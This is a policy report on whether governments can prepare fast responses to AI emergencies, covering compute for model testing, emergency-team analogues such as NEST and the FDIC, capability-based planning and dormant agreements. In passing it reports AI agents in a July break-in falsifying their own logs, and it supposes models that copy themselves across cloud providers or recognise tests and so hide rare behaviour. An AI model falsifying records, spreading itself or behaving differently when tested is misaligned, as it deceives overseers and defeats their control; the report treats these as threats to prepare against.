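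### The Act and AI companies

The US government has already used or threatened to use the Defense Production Act on AI developers, but not to get chips. In October 2023, President Biden used the Act's information-gathering power to make companies report to the Commerce Department on their largest training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei replied that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling the company a security risk while treating its model as essential to national security. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

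A priority order probably could not have done what Hegseth wanted. Commerce's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it did not offer a version of Claude without those limits. A cloud company could not make that argument, because renting out chips is its ordinary business. But the threat may have made other AI companies warier of promising help in an emergency, in case officials later made a voluntary arrangement compulsory.

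### How long new machines take

The times below run from the announcement or contract, except for Colossus, where the figure is the company's own for construction.

| Machine | Owner | AI chips | Time until it was running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first stage (2024) | xAI | 100,000 | 122 days |
| Isambard-AI (2025) | University of Bristol, with government money | 5,448 | About 22 months |
| Frontier (2022) | US Energy Department | About 37,900 | 3 years |
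| El Capitan (2024) | US Energy Department | About 44,000 | Just over 5 years |

The two American government machines are not quite fair comparisons. The Energy Department ordered them years ahead, to use chips that manufacturers were still designing, so part of the time was spent waiting for better technology. Isambard-AI used a chip that was about to go on sale. Its builders housed the machine in a prefabricated modular data centre and had a first section of 168 chips working by spring 2024, well before the rest.

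xAI moved faster because it started with an empty factory in Memphis and chips already in mass production. It brought in gas turbines when the local grid couldn't supply enough power, and environmental groups complained that it ran them without the necessary air permits. Germany had made similar choices at Wilhelmshaven, where it chartered a ship and skipped an environmental assessment. xAI then doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

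The Energy Department has since tried to build faster. In October 2025, it and the chipmaker AMD announced Lux, an AI machine for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and planned to have it online in about six months. Six months is still too slow for an emergency that requires action within hours to weeks, so a government has to rely on the machines that exist when the emergency starts.

### What 1,000 chips for five days would cost

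Suppose an agency needs 1,000 chips for five days to test a model, or 120,000 chip-hours. Leading AI chips have recently rented for about $2 an hour at specialist providers to $10 or more at some large cloud companies, depending on the chip and the contract. At those prices, the job would cost from about $240,000 to $1.2 million or more. At $4 an hour, it would cost $480,000, about 5 per cent of CAISSI's yearly budget.

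Keeping the same 1,000 chips on permanent standby would cost far more. A year of standby is 8.76 million chip-hours, which at $4 an hour comes to $35 million, three and a half times CAISSI's budget. A contract that guarantees access at short notice, or a share of a public machine that does other work in the meantime, would be much cheaper.

Public capacity is also large compared with the job:

| Source of chips | AI chips | Share that 1,000 chips would take | Time for the whole system to deliver 120,000 chip-hours |
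|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 18% | 22 hours |
| Frontier | About 37,900 | 3% | 3 hours |
| The 2020 consortium | 49,800 | 2% | 2.4 hours |

The consortium's total comes from the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium's own website. Its chips were older and weaker than today's and were spread across dozens of sites, so it could not have run one frontier model across all of them. Isambard-AI's chips are much better suited to the task, but taking 18 per cent of the machine would interrupt many other users' work.

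The number of tests that 1,000 chips can run depends on the model. If one copy needs 72 chips, handles 50 test runs at once and takes four hours per batch (all invented figures), the agency could run 13 copies and complete 650 runs every four hours, or 19,500 in five days. Catching a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs, which the agency could complete in 20 hours.

If the model recognised most of the runs as tests, the agency would need 60,000 runs, which would take the same chips more than 15 days. To finish in five days, it would need 40 copies of the model and nearly 2,900 chips, more than half of those in Isambard-AI. Computing power is therefore cheap and easy to find for a quick check of what a model can do, but a lack of it could delay a search for rare behaviour.

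### When a government needs its own chips

A shortage of chips does not appear to have delayed any government in the incidents of June and July 2026. The order against Fable 5 needed no computing. The outside reviewers of the July break-in used OpenAI's computing services and spent much of their time waiting for records. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it.

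Testing on the developer's machines is usually the quickest option because the model already works there. Moving it to a government machine can require engineering work, since developers write the software for running a model to suit particular chips. The US government supercomputers Frontier and El Capitan use AMD chips, while many AI companies use Nvidia's or chips designed by Google or Amazon. Copying the weights is easier, and a five-terabyte file would take a little over an hour on a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second.

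A government can't rely on a developer's machines if the developer refuses access or officials suspect the model has tampered with them. The agents in the July incident falsified some of their own logs, so testers would have more confidence in records made on a system the model had never touched. An isolated government machine could also have held a copy of the main model for testers after OpenAI halted all use of it.

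An agency also needs somewhere to run models that have no cooperative owner, such as stolen weights recovered from a criminal's server or a model whose foreign developer won't help. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can test it without the developer's permission. Classified testing limits the options further, because the chips have to be in a secure building and most public supercomputers serve university researchers.

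Defenders may need chips for longer than testers do. In July, Hugging Face ran the model that analysed its attacker's log on its own machines. A government using AI to search critical software for flaws, while attackers did the same with a stolen model, might need thousands of chips for months.

Computing power would also matter more if a government fixed its other delays. In the worked sum of response times, compute took five days but added nothing to the total because hiring and access took longer. If permanent staff, access agreements and legal authority cut each of those steps to one day, compute would become the slowest prerequisite and the response would take 18 days. Getting the chips in one day as well would cut the response to 14 days.

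Private computing power may be hardest to get in the worst emergencies. Under Gruetzemacher's framework for loss of control, officials might have to close whole cloud regions to stop an AI system from spreading, and the chips an agency had planned to rent could be in one of them.

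## Can a government prepare this speed in advance and keep it ready?

A few public services exist mainly to respond quickly. The United States keeps nuclear scientists on call and reopens failed banks within a weekend. The EU pays cybersecurity firms to stand by for emergencies, and an international programme aims to have a vaccine ready 100 days after a new pandemic threat appears. These services are quick at the jobs they do often but have been slower in rare, large emergencies, and most have recently lost staff, training or funding.

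### Nuclear scientists on call

In 1974 a person using the name "Captain Midnight" threatened to explode a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the authorities paid $200,000. Government scientists rushed to a nearby airbase, but missed flights and equipment trouble kept them from reaching the city. The threat was apparently a hoax. Six months later the government created the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, or NEST. Michigan Public's *Meet America's secret team of nuclear first responders* (2024) recounts the team's history.

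The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, runs the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST). Most NEST members are scientists, law enforcement officers and regulators who have other government jobs and take time out to train and respond. The regional teams have to be ready to leave within two hours of a call during working hours and within four hours at other times, according to NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)/Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) Overview Briefing* (2024).

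NEST gets plenty of practice. About once a week, it sends people out to an unexplained event or gets a question from a local responder. In one case, police found a radioactive puddle in a fast-food car park, and NEST traced it to someone who had recently had a medical scan. NEST also watches for radiation at large public events, and NNSA's *NEST* (2026) describes a summer particularly busy with such events.

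NEST's largest known test of recent decades came after the tsunami of 11 March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Kraus (2012), in *Overview of DOE/NNSA Consequence Management's (CM) Response to the Fukushima Dai-ichi*, gives the dates from the perspective of Sandia National Laboratories, which supplied some of the experts:

| March 2011 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Energy Department activates its experts in the United States |
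| 14 | The White House orders a team and survey equipment to Japan |
| 16 | The team lands and makes a test flight |
| 17 | First radiation survey over the plant |
| 22 | The department publishes its first data |

The first survey took place six days after the disaster, and three of those days passed before the White House order. Having the team pack in one hour instead of two would have made no difference. Japan had not asked for American teams, which may explain part of the wait.

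The field team had 33 people, 12 of them scientists, according to Argonne National Laboratory. They had to fit their instruments to Air Force planes whose pilots didn't know the equipment (*Aerial Measuring System in Japan*). They solved this and other problems within about 48 hours. It helped that nearly 40,000 American military personnel were already in Japan and worked closely with Japanese forces (AFSA's *Responding to the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*).

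The experts who stayed in the United States had a harder time. They worked around the clock for about six weeks, and Kraus reports that there were too few of them, which led to burnout. Commanders gave every request top priority. Officials wanted assessments so quickly that quality checks were sometimes inadequate. Some departments at Sandia were reluctant to lend people because their own work would suffer. An AI response team would probably face all of these problems, since the White House would want answers before the evidence was complete. The reviewers of OpenAI's July break-in ran into this with their early drafts.

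NEST's budget fell by about 5 per cent in fiscal year 2026, to $268 million, and the team postponed some of its training. In *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the Department of Energy asks for $321 million, partly so that NEST can return to full readiness in the middle of that fiscal year, around spring 2027. By the department's own account, one of the world's best-established emergency teams was therefore not fully ready in the summer of 2026, when it was unusually busy.

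The Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026) protects the team against some kinds of lost readiness. Each laboratory that supports the team must train responders as part of its normal work. Responders must pass proficiency tests and should keep working, as far as possible, during government shutdowns. In an emergency, the director can depart from the department's rules immediately but must explain the decision in writing within 24 hours.

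### Banks that reopen on Monday

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits in the United States and takes over failed banks. When a bank is close to failing, FDIC staff quietly look for a buyer. The authorities then close the bank, usually on a Friday evening, and its branches reopen on Monday under the new owner's name. For example, Georgia's regulator closed a small bank with three branches on Friday 1 May 2026. The FDIC had already arranged for another bank to take over substantially all the insured deposits, and the branches were due to reopen the following Monday, according to American Banker's *Georgia lender's demise marks second bank fails this year* (2026).

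This works well for small banks, and the FDIC has closed hundreds of them. It worked less well for Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets. Its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next morning with no buyer ready. The government guaranteed all deposits that Sunday, but the FDIC needed 16 days to sell the bank.

The FDIC has since focused its planning for large banks on selling one over a weekend or running it briefly while looking for a buyer (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Its inspector general made 11 recommendations on large regional banks, including training key staff for their roles and holding exercises across divisions (FDIC OIG). The FDIC promised to finish the work by 30 June 2026.

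The FDIC was losing the people who would handle bank failures. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that the budget for 2026 pays for 5,386 staff, a fifth fewer than in 2025. The division that handles failed banks lost 22 per cent of its workforce in 2025, and 28 per cent of those who remained could retire in 2026, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. If all of them did, the division would have 56 per cent of the staff it had before the 2025 losses (0.78 × 0.72). In March, FDIC OIG (2026) listed readiness for bank failures among the agency's eight top challenges. Such a division looks easiest to cut when few banks are failing, as was the case then.

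### Cybersecurity firms and vaccines

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve relies on trusted private security firms under contract to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It operates under the Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025. A member state that suffers a major cyberattack can ask for the firms' help and should get an answer within 48 hours. If a government doesn't need the hours it has paid for, the firms can spend them on testing defences. The reserve would suit an incident like OpenAI's July break-in better than a theft of model weights, because its firms know how to remove an intruder from a network but may know little about how a model behaves.

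The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, covers vaccines, tests and treatments. Britain approved its first COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so meeting the 100-day vaccine target would mean cutting that time by more than two-thirds. The plan is to do as much of the work as possible before an outbreak, by developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and preparing trials and factories.

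The clearest evidence that advance preparation helps comes from Uganda. During a 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, trial vaccine doses reached the country about 11 weeks after the government declared the outbreak, too late to test them. When the disease returned in January 2025, doses and a trial plan were ready, and vaccination began four days after the declaration. That trial used an existing candidate, so it is weak evidence of whether scientists could design a new vaccine in 100 days. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the technology used in the first vaccines shown to work against COVID-19.

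| | NEST | FDIC | EU Cybersecurity Reserve | 100 Days Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Regional teams ready to leave in 2 to 4 hours | Failed bank reopens on Monday | Answer to a request within 48 hours | Vaccine within 100 days |
| **People** | About 305 in the regional teams | 5,386 in the whole agency | Security firms under contract | A small secretariat; scientists and companies worldwide |
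| **Cost** | $268 million in 2026 | $2.5 billion in 2026 for the whole agency | €36 million over three years | $3.5 billion five-year plan at CEPI, its main vaccine funder |
| **Record** | First Fukushima survey after 6 days | Routine for small banks; 16 days for Silicon Valley Bank | Too new to judge | Trial began in 4 days in Uganda |
| **Decay** | Training postponed in 2026 | More than a fifth of the failed-bank division left in 2025 | None clear yet | US cancelled mRNA projects |

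### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

A government can also maintain a plan that turns out to fit the wrong emergency. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. Britain's plans did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. They also concentrated on coping with a pandemic rather than stopping it. Hallett's inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

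South Korea had also prepared for a particular disease, MERS, but its preparations worked against COVID-19 because the abilities it had built, such as approving a new test quickly and enlisting private laboratories, did not depend on which virus arrived. Britain had some abilities of this kind too. Its clinical research network, which supported the RECOVERY trial, would have been just as useful in an influenza pandemic.

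Governments could make Britain's mistake with AI. The American test under Executive Order 14409, for example, covers only hacking. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those planners consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Nobody can confidently estimate such likelihoods for a new technology.

### Planning by capability

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, the August 2026 paper by Mengesha and colleagues, offers a way to plan without those estimates. The team lists a wide range of crises and the abilities a government might need, then checks every ability against every crisis. Defence planners and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency have worked this way for years.

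The scenarios cover four threats: loss of control, power concentration, biological attack and cyberattack. For each threat, the team chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For cyberattack, the features are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Working through the combinations stops planners from filling the list with whatever worries them most. Of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners used in the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism.

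A capability is an action paired with a target, such as "contain" and "deployment", which means being able to cut off access to a model that people are using. For each capability in each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation?
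- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it?

They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three. For the second gate, raters divide the scenario into moments and find the latest one at which the capability would still work as well, at no greater cost. Suppose a model copies itself to one cloud company in the first hours and to ten by the third day. A shutdown order that takes a week to arrange then fails the gate, even though it would have solved the problem on the first day.

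A decision rule turns the ratings into priorities by setting the conditions a capability must meet. The last two columns apply the rules to two capabilities, using invented ratings, in a global catastrophe that does not threaten humanity's survival. Containing deployment is rated necessary and highly effective, but with significant side effects. Mobilizing institutions is rated necessary and partly effective, and its only downsides are the money and effort it takes.

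| Rule | Conditions | Contain deployment | Mobilize institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, at least partly effective, no severe side effects | yes | yes |
| Decisive only | Highly effective, no severe side effects | yes | no |
| Do no harm | At least partly effective, costs only money and effort | no | yes |
| Load-bearing | Necessary and at least partly effective | yes | yes |
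| Worst case | The same, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival | no | no |

A capability's rank depends on the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule. In the pilot of 13 capabilities, mobilizing institutions and joint international action ranked near the top. The gap between what governments needed and what they could improvise was widest for loss of control. In 62 per cent of the capability-scenario pairs for loss of control, a government needed the capability but couldn't field it in time without preparing. For cyberattacks the figure was 36 per cent.

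Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking holds under every rule, a government could start preparing before it agrees on how much risk to accept. The pilot is weak evidence that the ranking does hold. Four of the five rules require a capability to be at least partly effective, so some agreement among them is built in. The fifth, "decisive only", has a stricter test of effectiveness and gave a different order. That order also rests on small counts. Of the 28 scenarios, mobilizing institutions met the stricter test in one (4 per cent) and containing deployment in nine (32 per cent). A broad phrase like "mobilizing institutions" will also fit more crises than a narrow one, whatever its real value.

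The finding that most capabilities need preparation is more robust, because it agrees with the hiring times, clearance delays and legal gaps that other researchers have documented. The raters also assumed a competent government, so real ones may do worse. A full version would need people who have run emergencies to make at least 1,820 judgements per complete set of raters (65 capabilities × 28 scenarios). The team tried language models as extra raters, but says the models' ratings would first have to be checked against those of experts.

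The method tells a government what to have ready and leaves open when to use it.

### Agreements that wait for a trigger

A dormant agreement settles the terms of cooperation before anyone needs them. Chatham House, a British think tank, gives the example of hydrofluorocarbons, cooling gases that warm the climate. American officials had a full draft of a treaty amendment to phase them down years before governments were willing to sign it. When the politics changed, negotiators could work from that text, and countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

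For AI, Chatham House recommends agreements with a fixed core, which sets out what each country must do and how others can check, and optional parts that governments can adapt to the crisis. Existing bodies should enforce them, because a new one would take too long to set up. It also recommends national emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions and let officials demand data from companies, temporarily restrict a system and alert other countries. Teams of experts from allied countries' AI institutes could help, since the institutes already test models together.

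Much then depends on how the trigger is worded. Rules that require actual harm, like most of the reporting laws, were too narrow to cover the July break-in. A rule that applied when an AI agent entered another organisation's systems without permission would have covered it by 16 July, by which time Hugging Face had told law enforcement. But a rule that applied whenever someone found a way round a model's safeguards would be triggered constantly.

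A dormant agreement saves negotiating time, but governments still have to want to use it. That makes it most useful for steps that all sides would want in a crisis, such as sharing technical data about an escaped model, and least useful for steps that would cost one country's companies more than another's.

### Plans and exercises in the United States, Britain and the EU

The US government has issued more guidance than plans for AI emergencies. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to include AI in their incident response procedures. In 2024 the cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talked through a fictional AI security incident. It published a playbook for sharing information in January 2025. The October 2026 guidance on control incidents is voluntary. According to The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, no federal plan governs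 what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

Britain has good general systems for handling emergencies. After Hallett's first report, the government published or revised a series of documents, which it listed in an update to the inquiry. One is the Amber Book, its guide to managing a crisis from central government, which stresses that ministers and officials should agree on clear aims early (Institute for Government). In 2026 officials assessed all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities and had a red team challenge the results for the first time. The government's science office also published five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from slower progress than expected to a take-off (Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026)).

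None of this amounts to a plan for an AI emergency. The national register treats AI as a chronic risk, like an ageing population, so the capability assessment is currently the only way to plan for a sudden AI crisis. No department is responsible for working out what such a crisis would require. Britain's largest recent national exercise, in autumn 2025, simulated another pandemic. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. That finding is fair except for the most severe cases, which the Civil Contingencies Act would cover.

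The EU's arrangements come from cybersecurity. In June 2025 member states adopted a blueprint that sets out who does what in a large cyber crisis, and ENISA runs regular exercises, including one in 2024 on attacks against energy networks. Officials could use the blueprint if an AI system broke into European companies. It would be of little use if a model's weights were stolen without further damage, and the AI Office has no comparable plan for turning a company's report into an order.

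Mengesha and colleagues advise governments to name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis now, and to check which contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators are usable. This is the cheapest improvement, and it would work in all three places. Chatham House found that governments built these networks of contacts when the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic were already under way.

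### Objections to preparing

Emergency powers are easy to abuse. A president could call an unwelcome model an emergency, or use a shutdown power against a company that had offended the government, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that this worry is not just theoretical. Power concentration is one of the four threats in the capability study, and some versions of it start with the state. Chatham House says such powers need judicial limits and strict transparency. But the lack of a prepared power did not restrain the US government in June, when it used export controls instead. A purpose-built law could require publication within a day, a judge's review within a week and automatic expiry. It would reduce abuse only if it replaced the older powers for this purpose. If Congress left those in place, officials could choose whichever had the weaker checks.

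When true emergencies are rare, even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency receives 500 reports a year and one is a true emergency. Its first check catches 90 per cent of true emergencies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other reports. It will flag about 11 reports, each with about an 8 per cent chance of being real. If a second, independent check is equally accurate, a report flagged by both has about an 80 per cent chance of being real, but requiring both means missing 19 per cent of true emergencies instead of 10. This favours a two-step trigger. A flag from the first check should start only cheap and reversible measures, such as preserving logs and calling in experts, while a flag from both can justify a shutdown. NEST does something similar when it sends a few people to inspect a radioactive puddle before anyone evacuates the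 street.

I think the strongest objection is that a government can't prepare to police AI companies with those companies' own people, data and machines. NEST's scientists come from laboratories that the government owns and can instruct by contract, and even there some departments held back in 2011. AI companies have no such duty, and they hold most of the information about their systems. Governments can reduce this dependence by keeping some permanent staff, a reserved share of a public computer and standing rights of access. Large banks have to file plans with the FDIC for their own failure, and an AI developer could file a similar plan that lists every copy of its most capable models, who hosts them and how to switch them off. OpenAI had to work this out during the July incident.

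The cost depends on which existing programme a government copies. NEST costs about 27 times as much as CAISSI, but it includes helicopters, which an AI team wouldn't need. A hypothetical programme that costs $50 million a year and has a 5 per cent chance each year of saving ten days in an emergency would save half a day a year on average. It would be worth the money if a day's delay costs at least $100 million. A delay probably costs that much when attackers are using a stolen model on hospitals, but not when a jailbreak allows only what other models would permit anyway. Governments could also charge developers for the service, as the FDIC charges banks.

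Preparation can also give false comfort. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second in the world for readiness for an epidemic. Officials had also counted on the Emergent BioSolutions plant in Baltimore, which failed when they needed it. Such rankings mostly measure whether plans and institutions exist. A drill that starts without warning and records how many hours each step takes is much harder to pass without being ready. The public knows about NEST's missed training and the FDIC's lost staff because a budget request and an inspector general's report disclosed them. If an AI emergency team's readiness were classified, it could decay for years before anyone outside found out.
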